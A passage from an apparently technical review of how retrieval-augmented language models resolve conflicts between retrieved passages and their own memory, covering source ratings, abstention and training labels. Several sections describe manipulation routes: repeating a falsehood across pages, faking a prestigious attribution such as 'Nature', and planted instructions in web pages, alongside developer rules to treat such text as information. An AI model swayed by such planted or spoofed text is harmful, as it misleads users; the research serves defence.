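| Llama 2 7B, trained on grades | – | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on grades | – | 61.3 |

Some models did better when given the grades without being trained on them, but Llama 2 70B did much worse. Training on grades raised Llama 2 7B's score from 21.3 to 44.2 percent, but most of that gain came from ordinary fine-tuning. A version trained on the same questions without grades or explanations scored 38.3 percent when the test prompt included grades.

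The trained models also performed well below what the grades allowed. Every false article had a low grade, so a reader could have found the true answer by looking for an article with a higher grade, unless the retriever had also marked the real report as irrelevant. Still, the models were trained only on relevance grades and could apply what they learned to source reliability, which suggests that they had learned something general about what a low grade means.

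Later work has concentrated on how to produce the credibility grades. *CrEst* (2025) estimates them without human labels, based on how much the passages agree in meaning. This should work when the passages make different mistakes, but it could rate copies of the same false page as credible because they also agree with one another.

A simpler approach gives each type of source a fixed weight and uses it in the search. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies a document's similarity to the question by the weight of its source. A forum post with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below a health agency's page with a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, which scores 0.63. On a collection of 120 health documents, the weights raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72.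 The model needs no training, since many unreliable passages never reach it. But the collection is tiny, and the test assumed that the documents' metadata correctly identify the unreliable sources.

### Learning reliability from experience

A model might also learn for itself which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024). They fine-tuned language models on statements that gave famous people, such as Cleopatra, random strings as aliases. Each statement began with one of two tags, also random strings. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases, and the answers agreed with the statements that had one tag but contradicted those that had the other.

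In a second round of training, the models saw new aliases with the same tags but no questions. Afterwards, they answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the statement had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the data stated which tag to trust, so the models must have learned this from the pattern of agreement in the first round. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models.

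A tag of this kind works much like the name of a source. But the experiment concerns what a model stores in its weights during training, while in retrieval the model has to follow or reject a passage it first sees in the prompt. The results show that models can learn differences in reliability, but not that they would use them to resolve a conflict between a retrieved passage and their memory.

### Government above newspapers above individuals

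Models favour some sources over others without special training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured these preferences in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used fictional people, buildings, products and events so that the models had no memory of the right answer. Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The model had to choose between the two values, given as options A and B.

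The sources were also fictional, so the reputations of real sources could not affect the results. They included newspapers and government agencies from invented towns, people with ordinary names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

Let $C$ be the prompt without sources, and $C'$ the same prompt with source $x$ named for table A and source $y$ for table B. The preference for $x$ is the change in the model's probability for A:

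$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 without sources and 0.70 when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any bias towards A unrelated to the sources. Schuster and colleagues averaged this measure over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders.

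All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above individual people and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

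When models could reply that the question couldn't be answered, most rarely did so, although only the source distinguished the two tables. Adding this option left the ranking unchanged for 11 of the 13 models.

Asking a model which of two sources is more credible doesn't reliably show which one it will follow. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown with the tables. A developer who wants to know how a model treats sources therefore has to test it on actual conflicts between them.

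These results show which sources a model prefers, but they can't show whether it gives government agencies too much or too little weight, because neither table is right in a fictional world. The rule $p > m$ depends on the size of a source's advantage as well as its rank.

### Two copies of the same post

Repetition can easily overturn the ranking. Some influence from additional sources is reasonable, as a short calculation shows. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the outset, a government agency is right 90 percent of the time, and each social media user is right 60 percent of the time. If the agency supports A and one user supports B, the odds in favour of A are

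$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 6,$$

which is a probability of 86 percent. A second user who independently supports B lowers the odds to 4, or 80 percent. A second copy of the first user's post contains no new evidence, so it should leave the probability at 86 percent.

Schuster and colleagues compared these situations by giving the models one table from a government agency and presenting the conflicting social media claim in three ways. The results table shows how much each presentation changed the preference score, averaged over the models.

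| Presentation of the social media claim | Change in preference, in points | Source favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, each from a different user | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One copy that names two users | 6.2 | Government |

Adding a second copy of the claim from the same user moved the models about five times as much as adding a second user's name to a single copy. The models were responding mostly to repeated text, not to the number of people who supported the claim. Someone could exploit this in a retrieval system by posting the same falsehood on several pages so that the search returns it more than once.

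Adding an instruction to assess the sources and disregard "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen copy of it as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to give the same probabilities whether or not the prompt repeated a table. Let $f_t$ and $f_s$ be the answer probabilities of teacher and student, $U$ a prompt without repetition and $R$ the same prompt with one table repeated. The loss is

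$$0.2\, D\bigl(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(U)\bigr) + 0.8\, D\bigl(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(R)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second removes the effect of repetition.

For example, suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.6 when neither table is repeated. If the student gives it 0.3 after seeing the social media table twice, the divergence in the second term is

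$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.19.$$

If training raises the student's probability to 0.55, the divergence falls to about 0.005.

The training data covered only newspapers and individual people, while the tests used government agencies, social media users and tables without a source. The effect of repetition fell most when the prompt repeated a table without a source against one from the government, dropping 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5 percent of its ordinary preference for the government table, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. In the comparison between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

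These figures reflect both the fine-tuning and a prompt that told the model to consider credibility, and they come from one small model. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked as well in this artificial setting. Real web pages repeat a claim in different words, so duplicates are harder to find, and the fine-tuning has not yet been tried on such pages. The fine-tuning also preserves whatever ranking the model started with, accurate or not.

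### Source information on real questions

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested the use of source information on claims that professional fact-checkers had judged. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched for it on Google, and kept 611 claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages among the top ten results. For the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, the search returned a supporting report from the Mehr News Agency and a BBC report of Pogba's denial.

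Ge and colleagues took their ratings of the outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news organisations. They tried the ratings at three stages: removing pages from low-rated outlets, adding a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score during ranking, and placing a description of the outlet beside each paragraph in the prompt.

About 80 percent of the claims are false, so a system that always answered "no" would be about 80 percent accurate. The table therefore shows macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights true and false claims equally.

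| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no source information | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| – low-rated outlets removed | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| – credibility added to ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| – outlet described in the prompt | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no source information | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| – outlet described in the prompt | 68.3 | 73.9 |

Describing the outlet raised scores by about two points in three of the four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. Ge and colleagues report a gain of 10 points for Llama 3.1, but a fair comparison uses its best scores in their full results, which are 69.3 with source information and 68.5 without, a gain of 0.8 points.

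Using credibility in the ranking made both models worse. Ge and colleagues explain that a highly credible page may contain little about the claim, so promoting it can displace the paragraph that would show whether the claim is true. They add that reducing a detailed description of an outlet to one number loses information. By contrast, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon report a large gain, but they measured the quality of the search results, whereas Ge and colleagues measured the final answers.

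Another approach is to label where each passage came from without rating its reliability. Huang's survey of methods that leave a model's weights unchanged describes an experiment with Astute RAG, which has the model generate text from memory, groups the generated and retrieved accounts that agree, and resolves the remaining conflicts with each account still labeled by origin. Keeping the source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA, and raised it by 0.6 overall. The labels distinguish memory from retrieval, but the model still has to estimate which is more reliable.

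*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest gain. Its method splits a model's answer into claims and checks each one against every retrieved document. When some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the model receives this information and answers again. On TruthfulQA, with ten Google results per question, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60 to 85.03 percent. The method gives all documents equal weight, so Liu and colleagues also tried having the model judge the documents' trustworthiness before answering again. Accuracy then rose to 85.19 percent, or about one more correct answer on a test of roughly 800 questions.

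None of these three experiments trained a model to use source information. The larger gains in Pan and colleagues' work came with training, but also with grades that marked every false article as unreliable, and real ratings are less accurate. To measure how much training helps with real ratings, researchers would need examples that vary the source while keeping the passage the same.

### What developers tell their models about retrieved text

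The companies behind commercial assistants publish rules for how their models should treat text from outside the conversation, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, treats attached files and tool outputs as untrusted by default. Any instructions inside them count as "information rather than instructions", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The February 2025 version has a "chain of command" that ranks untrusted text last, below OpenAI, the developer, the user and the default guidelines, as Mowshowitz explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The chain of command remains central in the October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

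In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic similarly has its model Claude treat instructions found in documents and search results as information, not as orders. The document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training.

These rules protect users from commands in web pages, such as one to send the user's files to a stranger. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain of command as a way to decide which instructions apply. The edited Warsaw Pact passage contains a false statement but no instructions. A model could treat it as information and still answer either "Russia" or "Hungary", because rules about which instructions apply don't determine whether a factual claim is true.

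### Objections to rating sources

A single rating for a source hides differences in its reliability across subjects. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although the models they tested generally rank newspapers above individuals. Developers can instead rate each source separately by subject. Suppose a business newspaper is right on 95 percent of questions about company appointments and 60 percent of questions about medicine. If the questions are split evenly between the two subjects, its average is 77.5 percent, so a model whose memory is right 80 percent of the time would always reject it. With separate ratings, the model would follow the newspaper on appointments and reject it on medicine, but each rating would rest on fewer checked claims.

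People also disagree about which sources deserve trust. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than official accounts on matters that affect them. Judgements differ even without political disagreement. Ge and colleagues' human annotators rated 95.8 percent of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted about 70 percent of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.

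Models already favour some types of source over others, so leaving out ratings doesn't avoid these judgements. An explicit rating at least lets users see the judgement and challenge it. A developer can also base ratings on how often a source's past claims proved true, rather than on what kind of institution it is. People may still dispute who should check the claims, but they can then argue about particular cases.

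Good sources also make mistakes. If a source is right 95 percent of the time and the model's memory of a fact is 98 percent reliable, the source is right in only about 28 percent of their conflicts, by the earlier formula. An example from Liu and colleagues shows a model deferring too readily. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are. After learning that its documents disagreed, it changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages stated that chewing gum was an offence. This is a reason to treat a source's rating as a probability and compare it with the model's confidence, rather than have the model follow every highly rated source.

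Many documents have no public rating. Media Bias/Fact Check covers only some news outlets, and it doesn't cover documents such as staff directories or tenancy agreements. Ge and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with descriptions a language model compiled from web searches, but these did not clearly improve on the human ratings alone.

The owner of private documents can often judge their reliability better than a rating website can. A company knows who maintains its staff directory and how often they update it, and it can set one level of trust for the whole collection. Reliability is harder to judge on the open web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off between curated collections, which contain sources a service can trust but can't answer every question, and web search, which covers almost anything but with uneven quality.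 A system that searches the web will retrieve some unrated pages and needs a default level of trust for them, such as the average accuracy of a sample.

The most serious objection for a web-search assistant is that a passage's stated source may be false. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and asked them again with a misleading text added, varying the text's stated source. The least credible source was a post by "User123" on a conspiracy forum, the next was an article on a popular technology blog, and the most credible was an invented attribution to "a biography published in the journal Nature and verified documents".

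Qwen3 gave fewer correct answers when the misleading text was attributed to the blog or *Nature* than when it was attributed to the forum. In one reported case, a model that had usually answered correctly was given a question about a song on the French duo AIR's album *Moon Safari* that also featured in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. It originally answered "Sexy Boy". The added text, falsely attributed to *Nature*, stated only that another song, "Kelly Watch the Stars", had not won a particular Grammy award, but the model then changed its answer to that song.

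Part of this effect is distraction, since in many of the tests the added statements were true but didn't answer the question. The forum version also warned that the post gave no sources, so the versions differed in more than the name. Even so, an impressive attribution was easy to write and made the text more harmful. A model trained to follow reliable sources could become easier to deceive, because it would learn to give more weight to the name.

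Taking the source label from the retrieval system instead of the passage protects against false claims of origin. The search component has the address of each page it fetches, so it can write the label in a part of the prompt that the page's author can't change. A supposed quote from *Nature* on an unknown site would then be labeled with that site's name. This doesn't protect against false text on a genuine site, such as a reader's comment under a newspaper article.

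## How could a training set label counterfactual passages consistently?

The follow and reject recipes both train a model to give one answer. A developer could instead write a target that gives both answers, declines to choose or reports the disagreement. If users need a single answer, the developer can make every training input show which answer applies.

### Two answers in one target

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained a T5 model with 11 billion parameters to answer every question twice, once from the passage and once from memory. They made the edited passages with the name swap of Longpre and colleagues. For the Warsaw Pact question, the four kinds of training example would be:

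| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hungary | Hungary |
| Edited | Russia | Hungary |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Hungary |
| Taken from another question | Unanswerable | Hungary |

The second row contains the follow label and the reject label in separate fields, so the model no longer has to split probability between them. This removes the loss floor derived earlier.

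On 1,365 edited passages from Natural Questions, the model trained to give two answers got the answer from the passage right 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for a model trained only on original passages. A model trained on all four kinds of example but to give a single answer scored 85.0 percent, so adding the second answer barely reduced accuracy.

The answer from memory was much less accurate. With no passage, it was right 31.1 percent of the time, and only 7.4 percent of the time when the correct answer had not appeared as an answer in the training set. The model was often repeating answers from fine-tuning. Larger models can recall more facts, but size won't fix another problem with the design. With original passages, the two answers were identical in 93.6 percent of cases, far more often than the model could have recalled the answer, so it must have copied the passage's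 answer into the memory field. Its training rewarded this copying. A user who sees the two answers agree could wrongly conclude that the memory answer is independent evidence for the passage.

The two answers were identical only 18.5 percent of the time with edited passages, so the model usually distinguished edited passages from original ones. It may have detected the wrong names, but Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have detected unnatural text.

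A better target for the memory field would be the model's own closed-book answer, right or wrong, as in KAFT.

A label that gives both the passage's answer and the answer from memory leaves the choice to the user. In the earlier example, where the passage is right 90 percent of the time and the memory 80 percent, one of the two answers is right in 93 percent of conflicts, compared with 64 percent for the passage's answer alone, but at least one is always wrong. An editor checking a draft can use both answers, but someone who asks whether antibiotics cure influenza is told both yes and no and still doesn't know which is right.

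### Declining to answer

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, wanted the system to give no answer when its passages disagree. They left the reader model (the FiD design described earlier, with 100 passages) unchanged and trained a second, much smaller model called a calibrator to decide whether to show the reader's answer. The reader's own confidence was little help, because its confidence in the correct answer fell in only about half of the Natural Questions cases after they swapped the answer in some of the passages.

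They created conflicts in three ways: swapping names in half of the passages that contained the answer, combining passages that fit different readings of an ambiguous question, and combining passages from the 2018 and 2021 versions of Wikipedia. The table shows how accurately each calibrator decided when to answer, in percent.

| Conflicts in the calibrator's training | Tested on name swaps | Tested on ambiguous questions | Tested on changed facts |
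|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Name swaps | 98.6 | 13.6 | 28.6 |
| Ambiguous questions | 42.2 | 87.9 | 79.8 |
| Changed facts | 37.2 | 40.4 | 92.9 |
| All three | 98.2 | 54.5 | 72.6 |

Half of each test set had no added conflict, so a calibrator that always showed the answer should have been right half the time. The scores far below 50 percent suggest a stricter scoring rule than the paper describes, perhaps one that requires the right decision on both versions of a question. The changed-facts test also has only about 55 questions.

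A calibrator trained on name swaps detected nearly all of them but missed most conflicts between genuine passages. Training on ambiguous questions carried over better, despite using about a seventh as many examples. A developer who wants a model to abstain when genuine passages disagree therefore can't rely on name swaps alone.

Abstention also withholds correct answers. If passages are again right 90 percent of the time and the model's memory 80 percent, a model that abstains whenever the two disagree leaves 28 of every 100 questions unanswered. Following the passage would have answered 18 of those 28 correctly. Abstaining may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but it would frustrate someone looking up a colleague's job title.

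### Several answers without the false ones

Passages can disagree without any of them being wrong. If the question is when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for a professor of the same name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset in which the correct response lists every valid answer and leaves out the false ones. Each of its 500 questions has one to three valid answers, each supported by up to three documents. A question may also come with up to two documents that give a false answer, made by swapping names, and up to two irrelevant documents.

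MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of a language model that has not been trained for this task. The copies debate for up to three rounds, and another copy combines their answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, this produced a fully correct list for 34.4 percent of questions, compared with 32.6 percent when a single prompt contained all the documents. The gain was larger with Qwen2.5 72B, from 20.6 to 26.4 percent.

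RAMDocs would supply clear training targets for ambiguous questions, but it doesn't remove the need to choose an answer for the Warsaw Pact passage. The officials met in one country, so "Hungary" and "Russia" can't both be valid, and the model has to decide which one to drop. If only the edited passage is available, the target is an ordinary reject label. The format also takes more of users' time when they meant only one Michael Jordan. Even with debate, only about 69 percent of the answers Llama listed were valid.

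A model therefore has to distinguish between kinds of disagreement. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) defines an expected behaviour for each kind. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the correct category, its share of appropriate responses rose from 83.3 to 94.7 percent for passages that complement each other, and from 78.4 to 90.1 percent for passages without a conflict.

### Reporting the disagreement

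A target for the edited Warsaw Pact passage could read, "The passage names Russia, but the meeting took place in Hungary." This answer serves both the editor and the student from the earlier example.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviours that could guide how such targets are written. The model should flag the contested claim and correct it, make clear what comes from the document and what from the model, and leave the reader able to check. If it refuses a task, it should propose an alternative. The paper used the list to score models, not to train them.

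They gave five models from 2026 questions that all five could answer from memory, along with a document that supported a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the responses told the user about the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. In realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose errors a user is least likely to spot unaided.

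It is unclear how much prompting can fix this. According to *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025), eight models conveyed between 38 and 68 percent of the conflicts among their sources by default, and most conveyed more when prompted to. But Liu and colleagues, who developed ConflictScore, found that prompting had almost no effect on 100 contentious questions. They measured the share of claims in an answer that some documents supported and others contradicted. Their strongest request for balance lowered this share only from 51.3 to 50.2 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. The results may differ because a model can mention that sources disagree and still word its other claims too confidently.

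Training on disclosure targets might work better than a prompt, but it could also produce false alarms. Luo and colleagues observed that models occasionally flagged a conflict even in documents generated from correct answers. A training set would therefore need plenty of ordinary passages with plain targets. Answers that disclose a conflict are also longer, and a program that requires a single name, such as one filling in a database, can't use them.

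### Matched versions of one question

For users who do need one answer, the input has to show which source to trust. Huang proposes testing the same question under four conditions, varying the date, the independence of the sources and the instruction while keeping the candidate answers the same. The researchers would mark in advance which source should prevail and when the evidence justifies only a qualified answer.

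Suppose a model remembers Ortiz as a company's finance director, and the other candidate is Lund. The four conditions could look like this:

| Condition | What the model receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Verified update | A recent staff directory and a separate official notice name Lund | Lund |
| Plausible false update | An undated page of unknown origin names Lund | Ortiz |
| Insufficient evidence | A page about the company does not mention the post | Ortiz, with a warning that this may be out of date |
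| Counterfactual document | The undated page, with an instruction to answer as it does | Lund |

A training set can't consistently label the claim that Lund is the director as both true and false, so researchers would need to use invented companies or pairs of similar questions with different facts.

The test would count how often the model switches to Lund when it should and when it shouldn't. A model that switches on 90 percent of verified updates is using the evidence if it switches on only 10 percent of false ones. If it switches on 85 percent of the false ones, it is accepting most updates whether or not they are true.

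Huang proposes this design for evaluation and has not run it. If used for training, it would extend the earlier method, which pairs the same passage with opposite instructions, by adding the source, the date and a second passage as signals.

The training set would grow quickly, though, because two instructions, three sources and three choices of companion passage make 18 versions of each question, or 18,000 examples for 1,000 questions. The developer should keep some source names, date formats and phrasings out of training. Otherwise the model might score well on the test just by memorising which names go with which label.

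### What happens when the labels come from different datasets

Merging an existing dataset of follow labels with one of reject labels could fail, although it would take less work. An experiment in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* suggests why. It used reinforcement learning to teach models to answer when the passages contained enough evidence and to reply "I don't know" when they didn't.

In one mismatched training set, the sufficient passages came from questions that need several reasoning steps and the insufficient ones from single-step questions. A second mismatched set reversed this. A third set, PairContext, drew on both kinds of question and included a sufficient and an insufficient version of each. The table shows the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B in percent. "Wrongly answered" means that the model answered without enough evidence, and "wrongly declined" means that it abstained despite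 having enough.

| Training set | Several steps: wrongly answered | Several steps: wrongly declined | Single step: wrongly answered | Single step: wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient from several-step, insufficient from single-step | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient from single-step, insufficient from several-step | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
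| PairContext | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

After training on mismatched sets, the model decided whether to answer largely by the kind of question. Trained on the second mismatched set, it declined 95.6 percent of the multi-step questions it had the evidence to answer. PairContext greatly reduced wrong answers while only slightly increasing wrong refusals. Qwen3 4B relied less on this shortcut. Even the mismatched sets improved its results on multi-step questions, though PairContext improved them more.

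The experiment concerns answering and abstaining, so applying it to follow and reject labels is an inference. But the training problem is the same as in the earlier example of mixing CANOE's smooth passages with RAAT's clumsy swaps. If every follow label comes from one dataset and every reject label from another, the model can predict the label from the subject, passage length or question style.

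Pairing removes cues in the question, but editing can still leave cues in the passages. For single-step questions, a language model had rewritten the insufficient passages but not the sufficient ones, so some of PairContext's success on those questions may come from recognising the rewriting. To avoid this with follow and reject labels, a developer could run both true and false passages through the same rewriting step. The developer could then check for remaining cues by training a small classifier to predict the label with the instruction, source and companion passage removed. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier is right much more than half the time, the training set still contains a shortcut.

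### Labels for the Warsaw Pact passage

The labels below are illustrative and don't come from a published dataset. The question in every row is in which country officials met to dissolve the Pact, and the model's memorized answer is "Hungary". The main passage names Russia in every row except the last, where it names no country.

| Instruction | Source of the main passage | Companion passage | Target | Reason | Would reasonable designers disagree? |
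|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what the document states | Unknown | None | Russia | The user is asking about the document | No |
| Give the true answer | Anonymous forum | None | Hungary | The memory is more reliable than the forum | No |
| Give the true answer | Anonymous forum | Encyclopedia naming Hungary | Hungary | The better source agrees with the memory | No |
| Give the true answer | National archive | None | Hungary, noting that the archive names Russia | The event can't have changed since training | **Yes** |
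| Give the true answer | National archive | Forum post naming Hungary | Hungary, noting the disagreement | The post adds weak support to the memory | **Yes** |
| None | The user's own draft | None | The draft names Russia, but it was Hungary | The user could want either answer | **Yes** |
| Use only the documents | Anonymous forum | Encyclopedia naming Hungary | The documents disagree, and the encyclopedia names Hungary | The instruction doesn't rank the documents | **Yes** |
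| Use only the documents | Encyclopedia | None | The document doesn't say | The evidence is insufficient | No |

The table has no verified update because the place of a past meeting can't change. A complete training set would also need verified updates, as in the finance director example.

Designers would disagree about the form of the answer in two of the disputed rows. For the user's draft, the developer of a proofreading tool would want the correction, while the developer of a search tool for company files might prefer the draft's claim alone. For the two documents that disagree, some designers would have the model give only the encyclopedia's answer.

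The archive rows are harder to label because the right label depends on small differences in the archive's reliability. If the model's memory is right 98 percent of the time, an archive that is right 95 percent of the time is right in only about 28 percent of conflicts, as calculated earlier, but one that is right 99 percent of the time is right in about 66 percent. A designer who trusts the archive at the higher level might label the passage "Russia" to teach the model to defer to good sources, even though the answer is false.

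The alternative is to use the true answer as the target whenever the user wants the truth, and to make each source wrong as often in the training set as it is in reality. If the archive is 99 percent accurate and the memory 98 percent, they conflict on about 298 of every 10,000 questions. The archive is right in 198 of these conflicts, the memory in 98, and neither in 2. A model trained on these examples would learn to favour the archive, even though some of the labels reject it.

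Edited passages can easily upset this balance. If the developer adds 1,000 of them under the archive's name, each with the true answer as its target, the archive is right in only 198 of 1,298 conflicts, or 15 percent, and the model learns to reject it. Restoring the balance would take about 2,000 more cases in which the archive is right and the model's memory is wrong, and these are hard to find for facts the model knows well. It is easier to attribute the edited passages to a source like the forum. If the forum is right 60 percent of the time, the model's memory is already right in about 95 percent of the conflicts between them, so the added examples barely change what the model should learn.
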